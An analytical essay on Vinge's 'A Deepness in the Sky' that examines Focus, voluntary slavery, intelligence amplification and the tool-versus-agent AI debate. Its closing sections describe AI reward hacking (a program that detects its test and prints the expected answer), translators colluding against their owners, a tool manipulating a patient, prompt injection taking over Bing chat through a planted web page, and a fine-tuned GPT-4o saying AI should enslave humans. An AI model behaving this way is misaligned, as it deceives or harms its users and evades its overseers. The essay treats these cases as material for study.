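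Premise 4 is still doubtful, because Pham needs something that will last for thousands of years and, by Muir's reckoning, Emergent society was only about a century old when Nau's fleet left. Tony Zbaraschuk suspected that Focus had long-term failures the Emergents had not had time to discover, and he expected it to become another way for civilizations to collapse. It might also speed up collapse, because worlds like Namqem fail after using up their spare capacity, and tireless workers would help them use it up sooner.

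### Ezr's objection and Pham's reversal

Ezr judges Focus by what it has done to Trixia. When he realizes that Pham means to keep it, he confronts Pham. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Deepness in the Sky* describes Ezr as an idealist and Pham as lucky to have him.

By then Pham has also learned more about Focus's victims. One of them, Anne Reynolt, tells him in a confrontation about her war against the Emergents: "For fifteen years we fought them." Focus turned her from one of the Emergents' most determined enemies into their most useful servant. An empire that relied on Focus could do the same to anyone who objected, however good its founder's intentions.

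Pham gives up Focus, and his empire with it. Walton says in *A Finite Future* that he does so because "the price is too high", which means that Pham rejects premise 5. He can reject it without deciding that Focus would fail.

But he can't have reached this answer just by counting lives. Suppose his empire needed a million Focused people and replaced them every fifty years. Over a thousand years, it would use up twenty million people. If it prevented a single collapse that would have killed two billion, it would save a hundred lives for each one it took. These numbers are invented, but they are not extravagant for Pham, who has already saved a few billion people at Namqem.

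He must think the exchange itself is wrong. Trixia would be harmed, and strangers on other worlds would get the benefit. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may reasonably accept pain now for a greater benefit later, but Rawls argued that a society can't treat different people's gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person.

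Pham also has a practical reason to agree with Ezr, whose help he needs to overthrow Nau. He could go back on his promise to give up Focus after winning, but he keeps it and sets out to free every Focused person in the Emergent worlds. He would have no reason to make that voyage if he had only decided that Focus would do his empire more harm than good.

Nau admires the legendary Pham Nuwen and says so to the old man he knows as Pham Trinli. The admiration makes some sense, since both men have wanted to rule on a grand scale and have seen what Focus could do for them. According to Kara.Reviews, they differ in that Pham knows when to give up his dreams.

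### Does Vinge argue for the refusal?

In his acceptance speech for the Prometheus Award, which Stoddard and Grossberg quote, Vinge said that stories are "very powerful" in changing minds, and especially important in peaceful times.

Vinge gives readers some reasons to doubt premise 4. The Emergents have Focus and still lose, partly because their own translators work against them. An empire that depended on Focused people could fail in the same way.

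Vinge mostly uses examples to argue against premise 5. Readers watch Trixia ignore the man who loves her and Ali Lin ignore his daughter, and they come to feel that nobody should do this to anyone. That is a legitimate way to change someone's mind, since a person who has never pictured the victims doesn't really understand the harm. But it doesn't answer a reader who has pictured them and still thinks two billion lives matter more.

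Vinge also makes Focus easier to refuse. A reader's review, *A Deepness in the Sky* (2016), complains that the Emergent leaders are torturers and rapists as well as treacherous conquerors. Pham's officials might have treated the Focused kindly, but the novel never shows what that would be like. Nor does it show what would be lost without them, since Pham wins anyway and the book ends before another world collapses for lack of his empire.

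The same reviewer writes that embracing freedom means accepting its consequences, and that civilizations may fall. He adds that history has already proved that force can't maintain them for long. If that were true, Pham would lose nothing by refusing Focus, but Rome kept slaves for centuries. It is more honest to argue against Focus while admitting that it might have worked.

### What if people volunteered?

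Every Focused person in the novel is a slave. Within days of its publication, Muir asked what would happen if people chose Focus. He knew researchers, programmers and artists who would probably take a year or two of it if they had a decent chance of coming out intact. A few might accept it permanently for some greater good, like the "loving slaves" Pham imagines. Wim Lewis agreed that people would volunteer, because people where he lived already signed up for six months of gruelling, dangerous work on Alaskan fishing boats.

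Muir later made the offer more specific. Microsoft would pay a new graduate half a million dollars to spend two years Focused on debugging Windows. The graduate would face a 1% chance of madness or death and a 5% chance of memory loss or a major personality change. He asked how many 22-year-olds would be willing to try it. Lydia Nickerson objected that nobody knew the real risks. She also thought he had left out some likely injuries, such as damage short of madness that left a person unable to work in the same field again.

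Mary Kuhner agreed that there would be volunteers but doubted that they would be selfless. In her teens and twenties, she had chased a chess title. The obsession pushed everything else out of her life, but there was nothing altruistic about it. More recently, her laboratory had accidentally crashed its department's computers. Scientists poured out of their offices, and many found it acutely painful to be unable to work. She realized then that she did not want to manage a group of Focused people.

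Muir replied that patients saved by an HIV vaccine would not care what motivated its inventor. That is true, but somebody still has to choose the goal. Matthew Hunter pointed out that the Focused can't see far enough beyond their specialty to serve the common good. They would serve whoever gave them orders, so a volunteer who hoped to help humanity would be trusting an employer to do it.

Families might also pressure people to volunteer. When Zbaraschuk suggested that some people would accept Focus to give their relatives a good living, Nancy Lebovitz imagined a "nasty civilization" in which everyone expected each family to have one or two children Focused to support the rest. A child might well consent because their brothers and sisters needed the money.

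Muir thought the law could deal with such abuses. He proposed a limit of two years, a cooling-off period, counselling, and a guardian for each Focused person. Whoever put people into Focus would have to bring them out again and would be liable for any harm. The insurance would be so expensive that nobody would use Focus for trivial purposes. He also proposed training only a few technicians, paying them very well and monitoring them for life.

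Nickerson replied that these laws came with no explanation of how anyone would enforce them, and pointed out that the ban on marijuana had done little to stop people smoking it. Hunter imagined that when the two years ended, the technician would arrive, the Focused worker would insist on finishing the job, and someone would produce a renewal form to sign.

Another reader, Samael, expected the market to solve this problem, since employers who abused the Focused would soon run out of volunteers. Reputation does restrain employers when workers can complain, but the Focused care only about their work, and a worker who keeps renewing never comes out of Focus to warn anyone.

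Muir's ideal was a mild form of Focus that people could easily reverse. He would have taken it over a weekend to finish a term paper or two. Hunter warned that even a 0.1% chance of the effect not wearing off would add up. If someone used it on *n* weekends, the chance of getting stuck at least once would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

After fifty weekends this is about 5%, and after five hundred it is about 39%.

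### The competition argument

Even people who disliked Focus might have trouble avoiding it. Muir argued that a business with Focused engineers, or a country with Focused researchers, would beat any rival without them. He also thought the technology could no longer be suppressed, because three planets already had it and the virus was simple enough for someone to broadcast its genome.

A small example shows how this works. Two firms compete for contracts worth 10 a year. If both use Focus or neither does, they split the contracts equally. If only one uses it, that firm wins 8 and the other gets 2. Using Focus costs 2, which covers the volunteers' pay and care. One firm's profit is then:

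| | Rival does without Focus | Rival uses Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does without Focus | 5 | 2 |
| Firm uses Focus | 6 | 3 |

Each firm earns one more by using Focus, whatever its rival does. So both use it, and each makes 3 instead of the 5 it would have made if neither had.

Walton observes in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* that many readers said online that they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She thought it would easily become a tool of repression, because employers might come to hire only people willing to use it "voluntarily". The first volunteers could demand half a million dollars, but once every firm expected Focus, anyone who refused would be out of work, and employers could offer much less.

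The argument assumes that Focus gives its users an advantage. Zbaraschuk accepted this only until the society "stultifies" because its brightest people are stuck in their own subjects. Hunter thought few people would go into science if success meant time in Focus, and a reader called EdLincoln wondered why anyone under the Emergents would risk going to college. A country that used Focus might therefore do well for a generation and then run short of skilled people to Focus.

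Kuhner feared that such a society would also become unstable, with obsessions of its own that interfered with its basic needs. But she noted with alarm that the Blight, the mind-enslaving power in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, was stable. A society that worked well with Focus might keep its slaves forever, while one ruined by Focus would at least be rid of it eventually.

The harm Focus does to its users could also come too late to help their rivals. If Focus gives an advantage for fifty years and ruins its users after a hundred, the firms and countries that refused it may be gone by then.

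But Muir himself suggested containing it by developing a vaccine and distributing it widely. Many of the Qeng Ho threw off the virus on their own, so immunity is possible. If everyone were immune, nobody could gain an advantage from Focus that others would have to match. Muir wanted to leave some volunteers unvaccinated, but Nickerson wanted to vaccinate everybody because anyone who wanted slaves could easily target the volunteers. Under Muir's plan, employers could also demand that applicants stay unvaccinated, and the competition would begin again.

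### Does chemical concentration make people better at their work?

No existing drug produces Focus, but some people take stimulants in the hope of concentrating better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs, methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil, on forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Over four visits at least a week apart, each participant took each drug once and a placebo once, in an order that varied between groups. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the staff testing them knew who had taken what.

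Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the participants started eight knapsack problems, attempting each twice. They saw ten or twelve items, each with a weight and a value, and had up to four minutes to choose the most valuable combination within a weight limit.

This is harder than it sounds, because the obvious method of starting with the item that has the most value per kilogram can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12, while B and C weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth 9 each. B and C together are worth 18, but the obvious method picks A, which leaves no room for anything else, so the total is 12. With twelve items there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. Nobody can try them all in four minutes, so it helps to search systematically.

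The drugs made people try harder. People moved items in or out of the knapsack about seven more times per attempt on dextroamphetamine and about six more on methylphenidate. They also spent almost as long on the easiest problems with methylphenidate as on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil had a smaller effect on effort, which might have been due to chance.

The extra work did not help. Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of their answers fell slightly. Each move added less value on all three drugs than on the placebo, and people's first full knapsacks were more random. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs increased motivation but reduced the quality of effort.

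People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while less productive people tended to rise above it. This would be a bad sign for the Emergents, who choose their most talented captives for Focus.

The experiment used single doses and an unfamiliar puzzle, whereas Trixia works for years on a subject she had already mastered, so we can't judge from it how well a Focused translator would do. It does show that people can work longer and harder on a difficult problem while thinking about it less well, which is what Zbaraschuk feared would happen to Focused researchers.

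An earlier trial with chess players gives a slightly more favourable picture. Kuhner had guessed that a Focused player would make fewer careless mistakes but might use too much time. In 2017 Franke and colleagues gave methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and a placebo to 39 players, who played 15-minute games against a computer. With all three substances, the players thought for longer and lost more games on time, and their overall results did not improve. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, the players scored better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo.

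*Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement: Lessons from Chess* (2018) finds a large gap between what people expect of cognitive enhancement drugs and what the drugs do. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (2025) describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. This is a faint version of what the Emergents do to people, since the drug changes what students feel like doing. The review adds that the extra motivation can influence how well students do academically.

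Students take these drugs anyway. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) mentions a survey published by an Oxford student newspaper in 2016, in which 15.6% of students said they had knowingly taken stimulants without a prescription. The survey may not represent the whole university, but it suggests that competition could spread Focus even if it gave no advantage, as long as people believed their rivals were benefiting.

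### May people sell themselves?

Hunter thought the case against voluntary Focus was basically the same as the case against legally enforced voluntary slavery. People who sell themselves can't make the buyer keep the agreement, and they have no remedy if they were tricked into it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed such sales in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may not interfere with adults merely for their own good, which seems to imply that it should let them sell themselves. But he argued that we leave people's choices alone because we value their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act. The principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", so Mill thought such a contract should have no legal force.

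This would protect an ordinary person who agreed to become a slave, because he could walk away and no court would send him back. It would not protect a Focused volunteer, because the infection would keep him Focused even if no court enforced his agreement. To give him the same protection, the state would have to ban voluntary Focus or make sure that somebody ended it.

The best reply to Mill comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in *Harm to Self* (1986). Feinberg distinguished between having many options and having the right to decide about one's own life. People can use that right in ways that leave them with fewer options. If the state stops them for the sake of their future freedom, it forces an unwanted benefit on them, which is what Mill said it must not do. Mill's argument would also rule out too much. A volunteer on a suicidal rescue mission may also give up all his future choices,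 and few people would say he has no right to go.

In the Usenet discussion, Andrew Plotkin argued that we let adults choose college, military service and marriage, even though all three change people deeply and unpredictably. Hunter answered that people can leave college or get divorced without losing their ability to think.

Feinberg's reply succeeds against Mill's claim that freedom can't include the freedom to give it up. But Feinberg still saw a good reason for the state to refuse to recognize slavery contracts, because it is hard to be sure that anyone has really agreed to one, and a mistake would be terrible.

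Nickerson knew how hard this could be because she had worked in bone marrow transplantation. She didn't object to patients accepting a 5% chance of survival if they understood what it meant. But too many believed the odds didn't apply to them, because God loved them or because they were emotionally strong. Others never thought about how they were likely to die.

Such a mistake would also be harder to discover afterwards with Focus, because a Focused person who was tricked will probably just go back to work, whereas a slave can say they were tricked.

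### When the person no longer wants to leave

Nickerson said she knew people who would like to be loving slaves. She saw a great difference between someone who could still opt out and someone who had "no way to even wish to".

If a volunteer agreed to two years of Focus, then on both Mill's and Feinberg's views the technicians should end it on time, even if the volunteer begs to continue. Mill would want to restore the volunteer's liberty, and Feinberg would respect the volunteer's earlier decision to stop after two years.

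If someone asked to be Focused for life, Mill's argument would still require their release, but Feinberg's would allow the choice to stand if someone had confirmed before the infection that it was voluntary. Asking the person afterwards would be useless, because someone Focused by force might be just as unwilling to stop.

Trixia never agreed to be Focused. Nickerson thought that if anyone had asked her beforehand, she would have recoiled in horror. Muir thought she seemed perfectly happy at the end, and no worse off than a normal person who is a little obsessive about work she loves. They could both be right. But her happiness can't excuse the Emergents, or any slave owner could justify himself by making his slaves enjoy their slavery. Trixia also had a life and plans before the banquet, whereas a machine designed to serve willingly might have no earlier wishes that conflict with its present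 ones.

Whether to finish deFocusing Trixia is a separate question. By the time she has to decide, she can look after herself and care about other people again, and full treatment would probably destroy her natural gift for languages. Mill wanted to protect people's ability to make their own choices, and she has recovered much of that ability, so his argument gives Reynolt no reason to treat her by force.

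Feinberg's view is harder to apply because it depends on whose decision counts. The Trixia whom Ezr wanted to marry might have asked Reynolt to remove every trace of Focus, whatever the consequences. But after decades of listening to the Spiders, Trixia wants to go on studying them, and Reynolt can only ask her as she is now.

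## Does Focus amplify intelligence, and whose?

Trixia ends the novel with an understanding of the Spiders that few other humans share, and she could hardly have gained it without Focus. So perhaps Focus made her more intelligent. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called technology that does this to people intelligence amplification, or IA, and described it as another way to create superhuman minds besides artificial intelligence.

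An AI project tries to build a separate mind. Intelligence amplification (IA) joins people to computers, networks or one another so they can do more than they could alone. Vinge used the term broadly, writing that whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they have in some sense increased their natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

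Vinge thought IA was very likely easier to achieve than AI. Anyone building an AI must first work out what a mind is and then build all of it into a machine. IA starts with a person who can already see, talk and reason, because evolution solved the hardest problems long ago. Vinge also saw precedents in biology, and pointed to Lynn Margulis's argument that the great driving force in evolution is organisms living together for mutual benefit.

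The Emergents take the same shortcut. They can't build a machine that understands language, so they use a linguist. In the essay, Vinge suggested composite systems in which living things would supply "features we don't understand well enough yet to implement in hardware". This fairly describes what Trixia does for the Emergents, except that the benefit isn't mutual.

### Vinge's projects and his doubts

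Most of the projects Vinge proposed were modest enough for a university computer science department of the time:

- People and programs could work together on problems that programmers usually leave to machines. His example was hill climbing, in which a program keeps making small changes to a solution and accepts those that improve it. Such a program can get stuck on a low hill, where every small step leads down, but a person looking at a good display might notice a higher one.
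- Teams of one person and one computer could enter chess tournaments.
- Artists could treat the computer as a partner with skills of its own, where earlier software had only saved them labour.
- Decision-support systems could let the user guide the program as much as the program informed the user.
- Networks could help a team achieve more than its members could separately.
- The Internet could serve as one huge tool made of people and machines. Vinge thought this was advancing fastest, and that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed without the "group mind" of Usenet to advise the people who ran them.

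He also looked ahead to direct links between brains and computers. Even a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. At about five bits a letter, that is twenty letters a second, several times faster than most people type. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

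Vinge had hoped to show that IA was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

Vinge's plans for teamwork software look darker after the novel. He hoped the software would keep a group's attention on its project and separate the members' expertise from their egos. In the novel, the Emergents do this with a virus. Vinge himself warned that in politics, such software would simply enforce the power of the people who made the rules.

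### Who gains from Focus?

We can judge whether a technology amplifies someone by asking whose abilities grow, who sets the goals, and who can stop. Vinge's scientist with a computer does well on all three, because she can solve problems that were too hard for her before, choose which ones to work on, and switch the machine off and go home.

Trixia does much worse. Suppose she used to spend eight hours a day on languages and eight on the rest of her life. Once Focused, she spends all sixteen waking hours on the Spiders. She gets at least twice as much done, and probably more because nothing distracts her. The extra hours come from the time she used to give to Ezr, her friends and everything else she cared about, and Focus leaves her barely able to feed herself. The Emergents choose her specialty and her tasks, and while she is fully Focused she can't want to stop.

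Nau gains far more. He can follow the Spiders' broadcasts without having learned their language, and he can call on programmers, physicists and pilots without studying their subjects. He can also dismiss any of his experts whenever he likes. By Vinge's broad definition, Focus has amplified Nau's intelligence.

But Focus hasn't improved Nau's judgment. In 1993 Vinge complained that decision-support systems were too much like oracles, which give answers and take no guidance. Nau's Focused people are oracles in this sense. He can ask them about almost anything, but he still has to decide for himself what to do, and he ignores Reynolt when she correctly tells him to shut Pham down.

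He also fits the reviewer's warning about a sinister elite. Vinge had written reassuringly in the essay that in the modern world the losers of a competition pick up the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. In the novel, Nau makes the defeated Qeng Ho join his enterprise by infecting them, and Pham hopes to pick up the trick of Focus.

Focus might make the team itself more intelligent. In Muir's thread, David M. Jones compared a group of Focused translators with the Tines, the doglike aliens of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A single Tine animal isn't a person, but a pack thinks as one. Tony Zbaraschuk expected a Focused group to fall apart more easily than a pack, because people had designed the group, whereas packs had evolved. Even if such a group became a mind in its own right, it would still belong to Nau.

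### A partner at the chessboard

Vinge's chess proposal shows what a better arrangement might look like. In 1999, Mary Kuhner reported in Muir's thread that people had tried it. The teams made fewer of the blunders typical of humans or machines, but otherwise played little better than either partner alone, and often worse. The partners couldn't usefully share their reasoning, and the machine distracted the human.

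Later results support her explanation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Garry Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom adds much.

Even in a weak team of this kind, the human player decides whether to enter the tournament, which moves to examine and whether to take the computer's advice. If he gives up the computer, he can still play as well as before, whereas Trixia would lose part of her own talent if Reynolt removed her Focus completely.

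A closer partnership could change this. Kuhner imagined a computer that tracked every line of play she considered, so that she never repeated one or forgot where the pieces would be. She thought that to do this it would almost have to "subtly and coercively" stop her from thinking along mistaken lines. That seemed to her to lead back towards Focus, and she decided she didn't want to improve her chess that much.

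Andrew Plotkin suggested a chess interface in which the computer would remember and calculate while the player chose what to think about. With practice, people might learn to enter positions as automatically as they type. They could mark one line as bad, ask the computer to analyse another by brute force, and save a third for later.

Jo Walton saw something like this in Vinge's earlier novel *The Peace War* (1984), where chess players connect their brains to computers. She liked that it allowed both "the focus and getting away from it again". The Emergents leave out the second part. Plenty of people concentrate hard on one thing for a day or a month, but they can notice when it's time to do something else.

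### So many things to know

Sherkaner Underhill is always moving from one pursuit to another. In the 1999 thread, Coyu quoted a line associated with Underhill in the novel, "So high, so low, so many things to know," and contrasted Underhill's "scattershot brilliance" with the intensity of the Focused.

His raid on the enemy depot shows what such a mind can do, because the plan combined engineering, chemistry, astronomy and warfare. A chemist who cared only about the black compound would have had no reason to think about the sunrise.

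A little arithmetic helps to explain the advantage. Someone who knows *k* fields can combine them in

*k*(*k* − 1) / 2

different pairs. Ten fields give forty-five pairs, and one field gives none. A hundred Focused specialists in a hundred different fields have 4,950 possible pairs among them, but none of the specialists would look for one. A manager has to do it, and the manager understands each field less well than the person who works in it. Lydia Nickerson made a similar point in Muir's thread when she said that insight comes from having several points of view, and that a Focused person has only one.

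Most combinations are useless, and someone still has to work out the promising ones in detail. Concentration matters for that, and Zbaraschuk wondered whether the same number of ordinary people could have managed the translators' long secret collaboration with the Spiders. But the translators also had Underhill's circle to work with.

Phil Fraering, another reader, thought that Focus would move a genius away from superhuman intelligence. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the godlike minds of the Transcend have such short attention spans that they effectively live short lives. Ethan Merritt noticed that attention comes and goes in ordinary thought too, and that Focus is unusual because it doesn't let up. These observations about Vinge's invented minds suggest that he did not think of a greater mind as one that concentrates harder on the same thing, but they prove nothing about real minds.

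Underhill knows what videomancy is for during the years he hides behind it, though from outside he might seem to have become like the Focused. He can narrow his interests without becoming a tool because the purpose is his own, so the novel doesn't present narrow work as worthless.

### The willing slave

In the 1993 essay, Vinge also discussed locking up a superhuman machine as a way to control it. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each day for the masters would give the prisoner the equivalent of about 2,700 years to think. Sooner or later, the prisoner would offer them "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

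The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. He still found the dream wonderful: "Imagine a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way." Because it could do your day's work in a thousandth of a day, it could grant your every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. Vinge pictured a universe full of benevolent gods, and added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

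A slave with so much free time is hardly a slave. Vinge didn't ask in this passage how the slave became willing or whether it had ever wanted anything else. He answers both questions for Trixia in the novel, six years later. She is willing because technicians have poisoned parts of her brain, and readers have met her as she was before. She lacks a god's abilities, so her work takes up all her time. Nau would never wish to become one of his zipheads.

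Trixia also shows that a prisoner can outwit her masters without thinking a million times faster than they do. The translators think at about human speed, but they have decades to work, owners who depend on what they say, and allies on the planet.

The essay contains a much closer forecast of Focus. Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility after the Singularity. Superhuman minds might still want components with about human intelligence. Some of these might seem very human, yet have "a one-sidedness, a *dedication*" that would get them committed to a mental hospital in our era. He thought they might be the closest thing to human beings left.

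In the novel, ordinary people do this to each other without any superhuman minds. Vinge had also mentioned a rule he attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Nau would fail this test badly, but he has no superior nearby who might treat him the same way.

### A first day at work that never ends

Vinge returned to captive minds in his novella "The Cookie Monster", which appeared in the magazine *Analog* in October 2003 and won a Hugo Award the next year. Its heroine, Dixie Mae Leigh, has just started work in customer support at LotsaTech, a huge technology company. She has a desk by a window, friendly colleagues and a chance to make up for years of bad decisions. When she receives an insulting email containing a childhood secret that almost nobody could know, she sets out across the company's grounds to find the sender.

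Dixie Mae and her colleagues turn out to be computer simulations of people. According to an answer on Stack Exchange, the man who runs them restarts them every day so he doesn't have to simulate their homes or social lives. He gets rich from simulated people's inventions and discoveries. An earlier version of Dixie Mae sent the email, and she worded it to make the next version angry enough to investigate.

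Vinge hides clues in the office routine. The staff must finish every query on the day they start it, and they sign their answers with a shared false name so that no customer can build a relationship with any of them. Dixie Mae's colleague Victor argues that the company has hired the wrong people, because they are too clever or restless to stay enthusiastic about such a job for even a summer. He would be right about an ordinary company, but these workers only need to stay enthusiastic until the evening.

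The Emergents prevent boredom by removing a person's other interests, whereas Dixie Mae's owner does it by removing her memory. In some ways this is kinder than Focus, because she keeps her temper, her pride and her wish to help people, and nobody has to damage her brain. But Dixie Mae plans to improve herself little by little, and because she loses whatever she learns each day, her owner benefits from her hopes without having to let her fulfil them.

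Dixie Mae would also give misleading answers to the three questions, saying that she is building up her skills, that she chose the job, and that she could leave. Trixia at least looks as if something terrible has happened to her, while a visitor to LotsaTech would see a cheerful woman having a good first day. Dixie Mae can't discover the truth by examining her own feelings, so she needs a message from someone who remembers more than she does.

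In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed the story under "Nightmare analogies", next to a reference to how people treat animals. He thought it very likely that after the Singularity "plenty of unpleasant jobs will remain for critters of about human intelligence". He didn't claim to know much about that future, and compared himself to a tadpole speculating about how to manage wetlands.

His prediction assumes that the cheapest way to do such a job will be to use a mind that can find it unpleasant. In the Slow Zone, the Emergents have no choice, because only a human being can do what Trixia does. A society with better machines might be able to get the same work from a program that has no feelings about it. If so, it could not claim that it had no alternative to using Dixie Mae.

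## What does Focus show about artificial intelligence built as a tool?

By 2026 computer programs could do much of what the Focused do. Large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text, can translate, write software and analyse data. The LessWrong essay on Vinge and language models describes Focus as a technology for turning human beings into such models. It also finds that both invent answers, pick up biases in training and engage in reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading).

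### Are the Focused like language models?

Like a language model, a Focused person can be the part of a larger system that understands a vague request, which ordinary software cannot do. But a Focused person has one specialty, and so is closer in breadth to a chess program. If Nau wants to know about orbits instead of Spider grammar, he needs someone else, while a single language model can handle both and also write a poem.

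The comparison is weaker for invented answers. Language models often state falsehoods fluently, partly because many tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Trixia has no such incentive. When she calls a colour "plaid", she is looking for a word that will help her listeners. The closest parallel is a Focused researcher who is certain of a wrong idea, a case Tony Zbaraschuk worried about.

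Reward hacking is the AI problem that least applies to the Focused. An AI asked to write a program that sorts lists might write one that detects the test and prints the expected answer without sorting anything. A Focused programmer would probably hate this, because she cares about the program and not the score. The translators do deceive their owners, but apparently for the sake of the Spiders, and better grading would not have stopped them.

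Training bias is the best match of the three. A model absorbs the attitudes in its training text, just as the translators come to see things from the Spiders' side after decades of listening to them.

The essay takes these resemblances as a sign that language models do something fundamentally similar to what part of the human brain does. That may be true, but the novel can't be evidence for it, because Vinge invented the Focused. Their resemblance to language models shows only how well he guessed.

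A commenter on the essay remembered Vinge's AIs as more agentic than language models, meaning that they pursued goals more independently. The essay's author replied that people build agents out of language models. That is a fair answer, but it means that calling something a language model doesn't settle whether it is a tool. AI researchers were arguing about the distinction between tools and agents long before language models became capable.

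### The argument over tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute, which was trying to work out how to make a superhuman AI friendly. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought its researchers had assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent with goals and had neglected the safer possibility that it could be a tool, as most software is.

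Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to take it or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given the data D. The tool then explains A to the user, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, because its instructions are only to report which action would most increase P, not to increase P itself.

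Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year that a user often can't check the report. If a user asks a chess computer why he should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, its users may have to trust the recommendation without being able to check it.

Programmers could require a program to give answers that people understand, but then it has to choose its words by their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

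Yudkowsky mentioned Vinge only briefly in this reply. To defend his colleagues against the charge that they had overlooked an obvious solution, he listed people who had thought hard about AI without arriving at it, including Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good, Isaac Asimov and Vinge. He was right about Vinge, whose 1993 essay discussed confining a machine, giving it rules and amplifying human intelligence instead. Yet Vinge had since written a long novel about human experts who answer questions within a specialty while somebody else decides what to do, which is close to how a tool AI would work.

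Other readers doubted that tools would stay tools. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, one commenter imagined a program that reports its plan for world peace and then prompts the user to press Enter. Another pointed to trading programs and autopilots, which are useful because they act faster than people can.

They were right about the demand for agents. Companies now sell agents that write and run software with little supervision. The step from tool to agent is small, because a language model can produce a command as text and a short program can execute it. Karnofsky had argued that programmers could easily replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain, but they can reverse that change just as easily.

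In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considered the whole economy of AI rather than single programs. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so together they could do almost anything without any of them being a general-purpose agent. People could still build agents, but would not need them to make progress.

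Drexler used translation as his example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. He held that a translator can know a great deal about the world and still stick to translating, and that people can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems. In the novel, the translators collude against their owners. This doesn't refute Drexler, since a translation program need not care what happens to the people it translates, but it shows that his example depends on the program not caring. He also granted that AI services could empower bad actors.

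The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) took up the idea in *Keep the Future Human*, when companies were openly racing to build general-purpose agents, and he wanted governments to stop them. He defined artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A tool AI may have one or two of these but not all three at or above the level of the best humans. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he compared a tool with a chainsaw and an agent with a pet tiger, since a chainsaw is dangerous but has no plans. He was unsure whether people could manage such powerful tools, answering "a clear...maybe". For systems that act alone, he wanted a guarantee consisting of a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe that number.

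By Aguirre's definition, nearly all the Focused would be tools. Trixia is brilliant at languages, but has little generality and almost no autonomy.

### What the novel adds

Unlike Google Maps, Trixia wants things, so she is not a fair test of Karnofsky's proposal. But much of what goes wrong with Focus would still go wrong if the Focused wanted nothing.

Nau is the clearest case. A perfectly obedient Focused workforce would make him more dangerous, because he would have nothing to fear from it. Davidson and colleagues make the corresponding argument about AI in *AI-enabled coups*. Karnofsky's distinction covers whether the machine has its own goals, but not what its owner's goals are. Aguirre saw this problem and proposed both public ownership of some AI and assistants that have a legal duty to their users, but Nau would be very unlikely to allow either.

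A tool can also mislead its user when nobody intends it to. Even an honest translator who was fond of cosy English would have given the Podmasters many of the same wrong ideas about the Spiders.

Outsiders can also turn a tool against its owner, as the Spiders may have done with the translators. Language models have a similar weakness to prompt injection. A model receives its user's instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text, so it may obey instructions hidden in the document. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated this with text planted on a web page, which took control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The attack did not require the chatbot to have goals of its own. The attackers reached it through the material it was there to read, as the Spiders may have reached Trixia.

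### Does narrowing a mind make it predictable?

The Emergents assume that a person who cares about only one subject will cause no trouble in any other. AI developers might hope for something similar when they fine-tune a general model, giving it extra training for a particular job.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that went against this hope. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for simple code and gets code with a security flaw that the example never mentions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model afterwards praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans and suggested poisoning a husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues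 called this effect emergent misalignment.

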